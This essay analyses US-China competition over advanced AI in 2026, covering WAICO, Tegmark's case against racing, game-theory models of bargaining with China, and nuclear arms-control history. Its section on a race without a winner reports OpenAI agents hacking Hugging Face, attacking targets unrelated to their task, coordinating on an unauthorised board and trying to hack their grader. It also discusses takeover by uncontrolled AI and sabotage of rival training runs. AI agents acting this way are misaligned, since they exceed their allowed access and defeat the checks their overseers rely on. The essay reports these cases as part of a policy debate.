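Liu imagined two extreme futures. In one, which he called communism, AI makes everyone much richer. The other resembles the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, with a few companies owning most of the resources and a tiny minority using the best AI while everyone else has a weak version. He asked readers to guess which they would get if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever. To put it dramatically, he wrote, that would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He did not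 trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI openly and cheaply, and said this was why he stayed at DeepSeek.

The comparison is absurd as a judgement of Anthropic, but it shows how Liu's concern differs from Amodei's. Amodei worries about which governments will have the best AI, while Liu worries about whether ordinary people will have it. He sees closed models as part of the danger, even when a company in a democracy makes them. ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* earlier translated a similar argument from the *Beijing Cultural Review*, whose editors contrasted America's "runaway tech capital" with DeepSeek's "human-centered" approach.

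Liu also said he keeps working on something he fears because, if he slowed down, other companies would develop their models anyway and his career would end just the same. He felt he had no choice but to join the "cruel arms race". American developers often justify their work the same way.

The post had more than 100,000 views within two days, according to the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026). Zhang found the comments overwhelmingly supportive, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human". The next day Liu wrote that the views were his own and that he had not set out to discuss how unlikeable Anthropic was. DeepSeek did not endorse the post, but according to Zhang it did not ask Liu to remove it either. The state-owned outlet Yicai reported the post sympathetically, but its English article, Yicai Global's *Key DeepSeek Engineer Sees AI Surpassing His Coding Skills Within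 a Year* (2026), led with what AI would do to programmers' jobs. The reaction to the post's mentions of Hitler and Anthropic can easily make it seem more political than it was.

### China's rival offer

Beijing has also answered the American plans with its own proposals. In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO (Geopolitechs, 2025). The government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same event. Its 13 points range from AI development and infrastructure to norms for using the technology (Thome, 2026, *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*).

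A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the organisation's founding agreement (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended. The next day he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

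China therefore had a formal international organisation while the G7 had only discussed one. But Thome notes that little is known about what WAICO will do. Kendra Schaefer, a specialist in Chinese technology policy who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum*, doubts it will gain real traction unless a broader range of countries joins.

The day after the signing, Xi addressed the conference in person for the first time. He criticised the United States without naming it, opposing the "overstretching" of national security in AI and saying that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than one country's solo performance. He also warned against a "new historical injustice". Sheehan links this phrase to the party's account of China's past, in which the country missed the industrial revolution and foreign powers took advantage of its weakness. A ban on selling China the most important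 inputs for a new technology fits that account, and many former colonies have a similar account of their own past.

Xi made three specific promises to developing countries for the next five years:

- 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars;
- centres for applying AI, set up with regional groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations;
- access for 30 countries to a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather.

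These offers are modest. The training places come to about 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, and Sheehan suspects that China will follow through less than it did on the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of building infrastructure abroad, because its government has less money. Xi did not offer chips, which China itself is short of. But he also did not ask countries to limit surveillance, adopt safety rules or stop buying from the Americans. A government that spies on its critics would have to change to join Amodei's coalition, but not to join WAICO.

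China's most attractive offer comes from its companies. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on the eve of the conference, with the weights due to follow within days. A country that cannot afford the best American models, or is wary of relying on them after June, would find a free model more useful than a seminar. Running K3 would still take about a dozen specialised processors and a couple of million dollars, according to one participant's estimate in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*.

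Many Chinese developers seem to believe in openness for its own sake. Lily Ottinger, another participant, had heard researchers say openness was "in our blood", partly because they had learned so much from other people's free software. The government has a different reason to support it, since open models win China customers and friends it would otherwise have to spend money to attract.

It is uncertain whether the Chinese government will keep supporting open source. Xi said only that the world should encourage it, repeating a line from 2023, and Sheehan had expected something stronger. Officials have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to let foreigners download the companies' models, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). If China did restrict downloads, other countries could keep the models they already had but would fall behind without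 new ones. They would be better off than Anthropic's foreign customers were in June, but they would still depend on China.

### Whose power the offer serves

Western critics reply that China is seeking the same influence it accuses the Americans of pursuing. Schaefer thinks the popularity of open Chinese models gives Beijing a rare opportunity to make other countries dependent on its technology, and regards WAICO as a way of steering poorer countries towards Chinese models. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company Zhipu of trying to lock Chinese systems into emerging markets before Western rivals arrive. Quartz's *OpenAI says a Chinese startup is gaining ground* observed that OpenAI is trying to do much the same for the United States.

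The models can also carry Chinese political restrictions abroad. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, cites a study of a Ugandan chatbot built on an Alibaba model. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Local developers could in principle retrain an open model to remove such biases, but they would first have to notice them.

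Chinese promises of respect for other cultures have limits too. Johanna Costigan, writing in DigiChina, finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build a language model on its own government's data, its minority languages and traditional Chinese characters. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's editor, was reminded of Xi's 2017 Davos speech, which presented China as a champion of open trade. Within weeks, Schneider said, Beijing was putting economic pressure on South Korea over an American missile defence system.

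These criticisms are mostly sound, but they do not make the American plans more attractive. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States cannot convincingly present itself as the guardian of free technology while its companies dominate the industry and its government uses export controls to preserve their lead. On this view, other countries benefit most if Chinese competition lowers prices and weakens the dominant companies, but Chinese companies do not take their place. A government that thinks this way has no reason to choose between the American and Chinese offers.

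### How much outsiders can know

Censorship makes this evidence difficult to interpret. Liu wrote that he cut short his description of communism because he was worried about getting the post past the censors. His attack on Anthropic stayed online, but a post defending Amodei's view of the Communist Party almost certainly would have been removed. The supportive comments therefore show that many Chinese engineers share his anger, but not how many disagree. Foreigners can also misread the posts that do appear, because Chinese internet users often discuss politics in slang and coded language that takes deep familiarity with the culture to understand (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

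*China Daily* and the English pages of *Science and Technology Daily* are good evidence of what officials want foreigners to hear, but much weaker evidence of what officials think. The Fudan analysis has less of this problem because its English text is based on a WeChat article for readers in China. But its lead author, Yao Xu, is unlikely to stray far from official policy, since he also explained Xi's July speech on state television, in CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026).

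Chinese ignorance of the American debate is probably not the main problem. Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster who visited China in July 2026, reported that a large Chinese technology company uses an AI agent to summarise American discussions of AI safety every day (Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026)). Labenz did not name the company, and Anthropic sponsors his podcast, so his report is useful only as an anecdote.

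The views of Xi and a few people around him matter most and are the least known. His July speech did not mention Anthropic, OpenAI or their coalitions. It called for better measures against "loss of control", but Chinese officials have used "control" to mean human control of machines, state control of technology and control of industrial processes. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, thought the phrase probably referred to AI systems going wrong, but she could not tell whether Chinese leaders shared the Western concern about AI that pursues goals of its own.

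Some signs suggest that Chinese leaders take American AI capabilities seriously. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) reported that Xi's warnings about AI had become more urgent by early July. A month later, Stan's *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Beijing praised open AI in public but privately feared Mythos, a closed American model it could not use. That fear might make Chinese leaders more willing to negotiate, or it might persuade them to spend whatever it takes to build their own equivalent.

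## The case against racing as a coalition

Many critics of the coalition live in the democracies it would protect, and some do not want the United States to stop building AI. Most fundamentally, they doubt whether anyone could control the AI the coalition hopes to build first.

### A race without a winner

Max Tegmark, a physicist whose group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, published *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024, the same month as Amodei's proposal. Its subtitle is "the AGI Entente Delusion". He argues in five steps:

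1. If the West races to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), China will almost certainly race too.
2. Both sides will cut corners on safety to get there first.
3. Developers will probably learn how to build AGI before anyone learns how to control it, or how to align it, which means giving it goals that are good for humanity and that it will keep as it improves itself.
4. An AI that is smarter than people and that nobody controls will take power from them by default.
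5. So both sides lose, whichever of them finishes first.

Tegmark calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race, in which the winner at least ends up better off than the loser. He thinks the entente is more likely to lead to an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother than to Amodei's "eternal 1991".

The argument depends mostly on the claim that AGI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. If so, a coalition would lose control even without a rival, so it hardly matters whether China races. Otherwise, racing is still dangerous, but the winner gains something.

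In 2024 Tegmark supported the claim mainly by describing the state of the field. He said that AI companies spent much less on safety than on making models more capable, that safety researchers were resigning in protest, and that most alignment work trained models not to say bad things rather than not to want them. He also cited research on deceptive AI, but a reader replied under the essay that only two of the examples in that research supported his point, and that in some of the others the developers had not tried to prevent deception.

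The evidence from 2026 is stronger. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is about OpenAI agents that spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. According to Amodei, they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet. Milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

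Tegmark had also challenged anyone who disagreed with him to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He said he would not believe a company that claimed to have a secret plan, since even a company that loses the race is better off if the winner's AI is under control. Two years later, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues still had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and that it was not clear they would solve the problem. In the same post, reproduced in Smith (2026), *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

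None of this proves Tegmark right. OpenAI's agents were not AGI, and there could be a plan by 2028 even if there was none in 2026. His conclusion also holds only if loss of control is nearly certain. A coalition with an 85% chance of keeping control would be taking an appalling risk, but it could still gain from being first.

Amodei is more hopeful about the research. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He calls today's models a "gold mine" of insight and believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His view is a reason to think control is achievable, but it also implies that control may come too late at the current pace, as Tegmark had said of "scaling quickly".

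### Whether a lead makes AI safer

Anthropic replies that a close race is the dangerous kind, because it leaves companies less time for safety work. It also doubts that a Chinese winner would be careful. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than the best American models did.

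This reply accepts much of Tegmark's reasoning but treats the lead as time for safety work. The lead provides that time only if the pressure to hurry comes mainly from China, and much of it probably comes from elsewhere.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with each other for customers and investors, and would still do so if every Chinese company were two years behind. The Hugging Face attack came from an American company while America was ahead. Amodei answers that laws can restrain companies within democracies, and he proposed some in June, but being ahead of China does not get them passed.

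The timing is also a problem. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by then, so American companies would have to build the lead and use it up on safety in roughly the same two years. Export controls ease this problem because they lengthen the lead by slowing China, without requiring American companies to speed up. They are the part of Anthropic's plan least open to Tegmark's objection.

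The reader who criticised Tegmark's evidence on deception also thought that a crucial question was whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. An example with invented numbers illustrates why the answer matters. Suppose that a world where democracies lead with AI they control is worth 100, that a world where nobody controls AI is worth 0, and that racing raises both the chance that democracies lead and the chance that everyone loses control.

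| | Hold back | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people keep control of AI | 90% | 70% |
| Chance that democracies lead, if people keep control | 50% | 90% |
| Expected value if an authoritarian lead is worth 20 | 54 | 64 |
| Expected value if an authoritarian lead is worth 60 | 72 | 67 |

Two people could agree on every probability here and still disagree about racing if one thinks an authoritarian lead would be nearly as bad as extinction and the other thinks people could eventually recover from it. Anthropic would also dispute the 70%, since it believes a comfortable lead makes control more likely.

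Tegmark proposes going "full steam ahead" with tool AI, which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for its own benefit, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. Nobody could deploy AGI until its developer had shown with numbers that it was safe. Regulators already expect a jet engine's failure rate to be below 0.0001% per hour. The standards would cover both the development and release of AI that might escape control. He expects the United States and China to harmonise their rules once both have them, and to press other countries to follow.

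Amodei's June proposals are closer to Tegmark's than their disagreement about the entente suggests. Like Tegmark, Amodei compares AI to aircraft, and he wants compulsory testing and a government power to block releases. But Amodei would have the government step in when assessors found an unacceptable risk, whereas Tegmark would make the developer prove that the risk was tiny. No company could meet Tegmark's standard for AGI today, so in practice he is proposing a ban until the science improves. His line between tools and AGI is also harder to draw than it was in 2024, because companies sell AI agents as tools, and OpenAI's agents seemed to be tools before they attacked Hugging Face.

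### Ahead in what, and for how long

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that Chinese AI projects would run risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". He thought that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he calls Amodei's reasoning an "incomplete link chain", a debating term for an argument with steps missing between premise and conclusion.

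Bauschard first asks what the lead is supposed to be in. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI working in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He also asks how long the lead would last, since an American company could release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. He is concerned with a gap that changes what one side can do to the other. If China could launch cyberattacks that American systems could not detect, counter or recover from, that would be a serious advantage. The advantage would have to work outside a benchmark, overcome the other side's countermeasures and last beyond the next model release.

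These questions are worth asking about an American lead too. Amodei's comparison of Second World War Marines with medieval swordsmen implies that a three-year lead would be overwhelming in almost everything. He imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses that assigns 10 million each to military strategy, making drones, weapons research and other tasks. Anthropic adds that governments can use some improvements quickly. If a new model is better at finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating swarms of drones, the government that controls it could deploy it within weeks.

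This is most convincing for cyberattacks, which need little beyond software and computers. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who reacted to Mythos Preview by writing that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had "mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun".

It is less convincing for drones. The Marines had rifles, ships and the factories that made them, and clever strategists could not have given a medieval army any of those in three years. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) argues that America is weak in robots, drones, batteries and other industries, and that its weapons therefore often cost orders of magnitude more than the systems they are meant to attack or defend against. A better model might quickly design a better drone, but someone would still have to make a million of them, and China is much better placed to do that. AI may eventually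 help America build the factories, but China would have time to respond during construction.

The comparison also assumes a three-year lead, which is longer than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for with better policy. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the actual gap at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months, and notes that the gap shrank while Washington was tightening export controls. It predicts that competitors will copy AGI, and points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. During that time, the United States could not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe.

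Amodei could answer that AI is different because it helps to build its successors, so a small lead may grow. The shrinking gap is evidence against this, but it is not conclusive, because he says the sharp acceleration from AI building AI began only in the summer of 2026.

Nuclear weapons make the value of a lead still harder to judge. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) leaves open whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people destructive abilities. In the second case, being ahead of China would offer little protection, because a terrorist group would not need the best model to carry out an attack.

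The opposite case also carries a risk. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

Bauschard also notes that Amodei worries about AI escaping human control but, when discussing China, assumes that it will obey whichever government owns it. He asks why the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make factories, minerals and alliances unimportant. His argument here overlaps with Tegmark's. A modest lead in controllable AI gives the coalition a modest advantage, while an overwhelming advantage would probably require AI that nobody yet knows how to control. The entente needs something in between, AI strong enough to overturn the military balance but still reliably obedient. Building it may be possible,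 but it is much harder than staying ahead.

### Dangers outside the coalition

A coalition that controlled its own AI would still face risks from AI built elsewhere. Jordan Ryan made this argument in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), written for the Toda Peace Institute and published the day after the American government cut foreigners off from Fable. Ryan welcomes Amodei's call for binding regulation at home but finds the international half of the plan much weaker. An engineered disease would spread to members and non-members alike, and the effects of an AI that escaped control could too.

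Ryan thinks any serious system needs verification and legitimacy. Inspectors need access to the places where the dangers are, which may not be places the coalition trusts. Countries are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. He complains that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak health systems and cyberdefences and would suffer badly if something went wrong.

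Amodei often compares AI to nuclear weapons, and Ryan thinks he has missed what the comparison implies. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency covered rivals as well as friends. He makes four proposals:

- The UN General Assembly should begin a process on verifying frontier AI before the next major advance in capability.
- The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks should have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting.
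- Governments should use their experience of arms control to design verification that works between rivals who don't trust each other.
- A body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition should have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them. The UN would work alongside regional organisations and independent assessors.

Amodei answers that the coalition can grow until, ideally, it includes everyone. He could add that most of the world's best models come from American companies, so rules covering only the United States would already apply to many of the most dangerous systems. A small group can also agree on a testing standard much faster than the UN General Assembly can.

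Starting with a small coalition is sensible, but the order in which countries join matters. China is the only country besides the United States with companies near the frontier, yet under Amodei's plan it would probably be among the last to join. Nuclear history suggests including a rival earlier. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main nuclear exporters formed a small group to restrict sensitive sales. The Soviet Union was one of its seven original members, and the United States worked with it on this shared danger even though it was not a democracy.

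Ryan's own plan also has a gap, because the General Assembly cannot compel the United States or China to admit inspectors, and a new body could restrict an American model only if the US government allowed it. Ryan acknowledges that verification is difficult. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention after years of negotiation. He concludes that governments should start early, which is reasonable, but the episode also shows that a democracy can be the country that refuses inspection.

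The two approaches are compatible in principle, since democracies could test their own models together while working with China on verification. Amodei's proposal to deny China chips makes it harder to do both, but whether it makes China more or less willing to agree is a separate question.

### Who checks the democracies

Critics of AI nationalism, the belief that one's own country must win the AI race, object to dividing the world into democracies and authoritarian states. A government that is authoritarian at home will not necessarily attack other countries, and Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of Chinese AI. These critics would judge any country with powerful AI, including the United States, by whether it is aggressive.

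The distinction is useful, but it doesn't refute Amodei's case. He worries about repression inside China as well as conquest, and Taiwan has good reason to fear both. A government that faces no elections or free press can also prepare for war with less opposition at home. Still, elected governments have started wars, so a coalition's neighbours would need more assurance than its members' constitutions provide.

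The idea of a race with China can also serve commercial interests. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that America "must win the AI war". The investor Marc Andreessen cited the threat from China in an essay against AI safety regulation. Amodei cites the same threat but asks for more regulation, so it would be unfair to treat his argument as just an excuse to avoid rules. But once politicians accept that winning matters above all else, they may find Andreessen's conclusion easier to act on than Amodei's.

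Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls, but writes in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that he thinks aggressively adversarial talk about China is unlikely to lead to good outcomes. He also observes that if an AI can take over, whoever controls it can too. This applies to a president or a chief executive in a democracy as much as to Xi Jinping.

Amodei agrees about the danger, and his proposed limits on governments are more specific than most of his foreign policy proposals. Besides banning fully autonomous weapons at home, he wants courts and legislatures to oversee them wherever they operate. A judge or legal panel might have the power to switch them off, or developers might train them to respond to legitimate oversight. He would also give anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government access to AI at least as good as the AI the government is using against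 them.

Amodei proposes regulating companies and strengthening their internal checks. He cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body intended to hold the company to its mission, and says the industry should look for ways to go further. He had also suggested in January that AI companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, use their products for propaganda or let individuals use huge amounts of compute without accountability. He does not think it is safe to entrust AI entirely to either governments or companies, and he wants each to check the other.

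These are serious proposals, but the institutions they would restrain have to adopt them. A president who wanted to use AI against opponents would have little reason to sign a law forbidding it, and a company can change a voluntary promise. Competition with China makes adoption harder, because officials can describe any limit as helping China. The coalition also could not easily discipline its most important member, the United States. If the United States broke the rules on surveillance, the other members could hardly deny it chips that American companies design.

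Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, goes further and accuses the companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent while talking about respect for democracy. Amodei accepts that society must have a say and hopes that slower progress would leave more time for public debate. Americans can at least elect a Congress that might regulate Anthropic and OpenAI, but people in the coalition's other countries would bear the same risks without a vote in that election.

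## Whether a larger lead makes agreement with China more likely

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both expect China to become easier to bargain with as it falls further behind. Anthropic makes the same claim in its policy papers. As an argument about leverage, it has four steps:

1. The democracies build a lead in AI that China can see and cannot quickly close.
2. Chinese leaders conclude that if they keep competing, they will fall further behind.
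3. The coalition offers them something better, such as chips, new medicines and security from attack.
4. China accepts limits in return, for instance on military AI or on the most dangerous kinds of training.

The argument that a larger lead makes China more likely to agree is reasonable but incomplete. People often settle when they expect their position to get worse, but a government that expects to be weaker next year can also use the strength it still has to prevent that. The coalition's offer therefore has to be better for Beijing than either resisting now or continuing to compete and losing.

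### Why a weakening state might refuse

In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight, since war is costly and some peaceful division of what they are fighting over would leave both better off. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a state that is losing strength cannot rely on the promises its rival makes today. The same problem undermines Aschenbrenner's offer. Robert Powell developed this idea in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), showing that large, rapid shifts in power can make a deal impossible even when both sides know all the facts, because the rising state cannot hand over enough today to make up for what the other side expects to lose later.

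If the American lead in AI kept growing, the United States would be the rising power, a role people usually assign to China, and China would be the one with reason to act early.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the coalition and China divide stakes worth 1 in every round, which lasts perhaps a year. China can resist now, for example by cutting off essential minerals or sabotaging data centres. Resisting brings a one-time loss of c but secures China 0.4 of the stakes in every round. Or China can wait and take what the coalition offers. The coalition can offer at most all of the stakes in the first round, and after that it will be so far ahead that it leaves China only 0.15 in each later round. China values each round at 0.9 times the one before.

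- Resisting is worth 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) − c, or 4 − c.
- Waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.15 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …), or 1 + 0.15 × 9 = 2.35.

No deal can hold if c is below 1.65, which is more than four rounds of the share China would secure by resisting. The coalition has offered everything it has in the first round, and it still isn't enough. The result depends heavily on what China expects later:

| China's share in each later round | The most that waiting is worth | Cost of resisting needed for a deal |
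|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.35 | 1.65 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| One third | 4 | None |

If a bigger lead means a smaller later share for China, it makes agreement harder, contrary to the leverage argument.

The result changes if the coalition can guarantee that it won't take back the later benefits, even once it is strong enough to want to. It could also offer less at the start. If it guaranteed China 0.4 in every round, China would get as much as it could by resisting, without losing c. The coalition would keep the other 0.6.

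Few of the benefits in the companies' plans are guaranteed, because the coalition could later withdraw a model or an export licence. Chips already installed in Chinese data centres would be much harder to take back, but they would also shrink the coalition's lead. The United States could instead accept limits on its own military AI and let China verify them, but that would also give up some of its advantage.

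A supporter of the leverage argument can reply, within the same model, that a big enough lead would also reduce what China could secure by resisting. If that fell from 0.4 to 0.25 per round, resisting would be worth 2.5 − c, and a deal would be possible even if c were only 0.15 and China expected just 0.15 later. So an overwhelming lead, once established, might well produce an agreement, on harsh terms. The danger is greatest while the coalition is pulling ahead and China can still do something about it. Aschenbrenner wanted to make the offer once it was clear that the United States would win, but the country would have to get through that period first.

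The example also assumes that Chinese leaders care a lot about the future. If they valued each round only half as much as the one before, waiting would be worth 1.15 and resisting at most 0.8, so they would take the money. Xi Jinping faces no term limit and has reason to think further ahead than that.

Finally, China has this problem only if it expects to weaken. If it expects to catch up, Washington has the problem instead, and must consider what a stronger China would do in ten years and whether to act first. Export controls are partly a response to that concern.

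### Sabotage as a form of resistance

The most uncertain number in the example is how much China would lose by resisting. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states can already stop a rival from getting too far ahead. If one country made a bid for AI dominance, others could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, launch cyberattacks on its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Because everyone knows this, nobody should expect such a bid to succeed. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

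If they are right, the coalition can have a moderate lead but not a commanding one, because China would disrupt an attempt to gain one. Washington would then have to bargain with a China that could still do it serious harm. That might well produce an agreement, but the reason would be mutual vulnerability rather than the coalition's lead.

There are several good objections to the thesis. AI research advances gradually, with no event as easy to recognise as a missile launch, so nobody knows which training run to attack. A government could strike far too early or notice too late. Destroying a data centre would also leave the algorithms and any copies of the model stored elsewhere, so an attack would mostly delay the victim, which would hide and protect its next project better.

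The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also flawed, because mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas this kind of deterrence requires a country to attack first. For China, that would mean bombing sites in a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. Iran did attack data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, but it was already at war and had much less to lose by escalating.

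Covert sabotage is a more realistic threat than bombing because it costs less and is easier to deny. But its success depends on who has the better cyber capabilities, and a large American lead in AI would probably give the United States the advantage. A coalition that could protect its own data centres and break into China's would not be deterred by the threat of sabotage. A Chinese leader who saw this coming would have another reason to act before the lead got that large.

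### Three nuclear negotiations

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, Bernard Baruch presented its plan for international control to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed first, with detailed controls to follow. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

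This fits the commitment argument well. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while the Americans still had the only bombs, and then trust them to keep their side of the agreement. It resisted instead, building a bomb as fast as it could. The case is not conclusive, however, because Stalin might have rejected any plan that let in foreign inspectors, whatever the balance of power.

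The first big agreement to limit the superpowers' nuclear arsenals came after the United States had lost most of its lead. In 1967, when the United States had far more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union, President Johnson urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, and Kosygin refused. The Soviet Union built more missiles over the next few years, and the two countries signed the SALT I agreements in May 1972. One froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers at about 1,600 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States, and the other restricted missile defences.

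But leverage also played a part in SALT I. The United States was ahead in defensive technology and in putting several warheads on one missile, and Nixon's officials thought the planned American defence system gave Moscow a reason to negotiate. In return, Moscow got a treaty limiting that system. Each side could also check the other's launchers by satellite, but nobody can check an AI model that way.

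The best example of leverage leading to an agreement is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The Soviet Union had been deploying SS-20 missiles that could reach Western Europe. NATO responded in 1979 by deciding to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate. When the first ones arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. It returned in 1985, and in December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, and each country sent inspectors to monitor the other.

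Without the American missiles, Moscow would have had little reason to give up its own. But the pressure first led the Soviets to walk out of the talks, and the treaty also required a new Soviet leader who wanted one. The Americans had said from the start what would make their missiles unnecessary, and they destroyed them when they got it. Anthropic has never said what would end the chip controls. If the INF Treaty is the model, a lead in AI is most useful for bargaining when whoever holds it is willing to trade some of it away.

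Three cases from another technology cannot establish whether a larger lead makes agreement with China more likely, but they suggest that a large lead is not enough to produce an agreement and that rough equality is not an obstacle to one.

### China's own leverage

In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms on its blacklist. China responded in October by announcing sweeping controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. It refines about nine tenths of the world's supply. Trump then threatened an extra 100% tariff. At the end of the month he and Xi agreed a truce, under which both countries suspended their new restrictions for a year and the United States cut some tariffs.

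China responded to pressure by threatening to withhold something the Americans needed, rather than by offering a concession, and got the new rule suspended within weeks. In terms of the example, this kind of resistance has a low c, at least in the short run. But c rises each time, because other countries respond by opening their own mines and refineries.

The truce was still a deal between rivals who did not trust each other, so the commitment argument must be incomplete. But the truce was short and reversible. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two sides extended it by only two months, and that American officials thought rare-earth deliveries were falling short. Each government could honor the truce without becoming much weaker than the other. Beijing would have to give up much more to accept permanent inferiority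 in AI.

The offer of benefits has not worked very well either. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that there had been a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200 chips because the Chinese were trying to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

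If he is right, China is giving up useful computing power today to avoid depending on America later, as the commitment argument predicts. A less dramatic explanation is that the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip and Chinese companies have found ways to rent better ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes in an August 2026 report that the White House believes Moonshot used cloud services to train Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

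### How large the lead is now

Both arguments depend on how far ahead the United States is, and the estimates from 2026 differ a good deal:

- **April:** the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 and put it about eight months behind the best American models, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.
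- **Summer:** Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic said six to nine months, and his counterpart at OpenAI, Sasha Baker, guessed about six, in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a podcast recorded after the release of Kimi K3.
- **July:** Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put that model at least four months behind, with six as his best guess.
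- **After Kimi K3:** Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.
- **Late November:** Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, as export controls and action against distillation took effect, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

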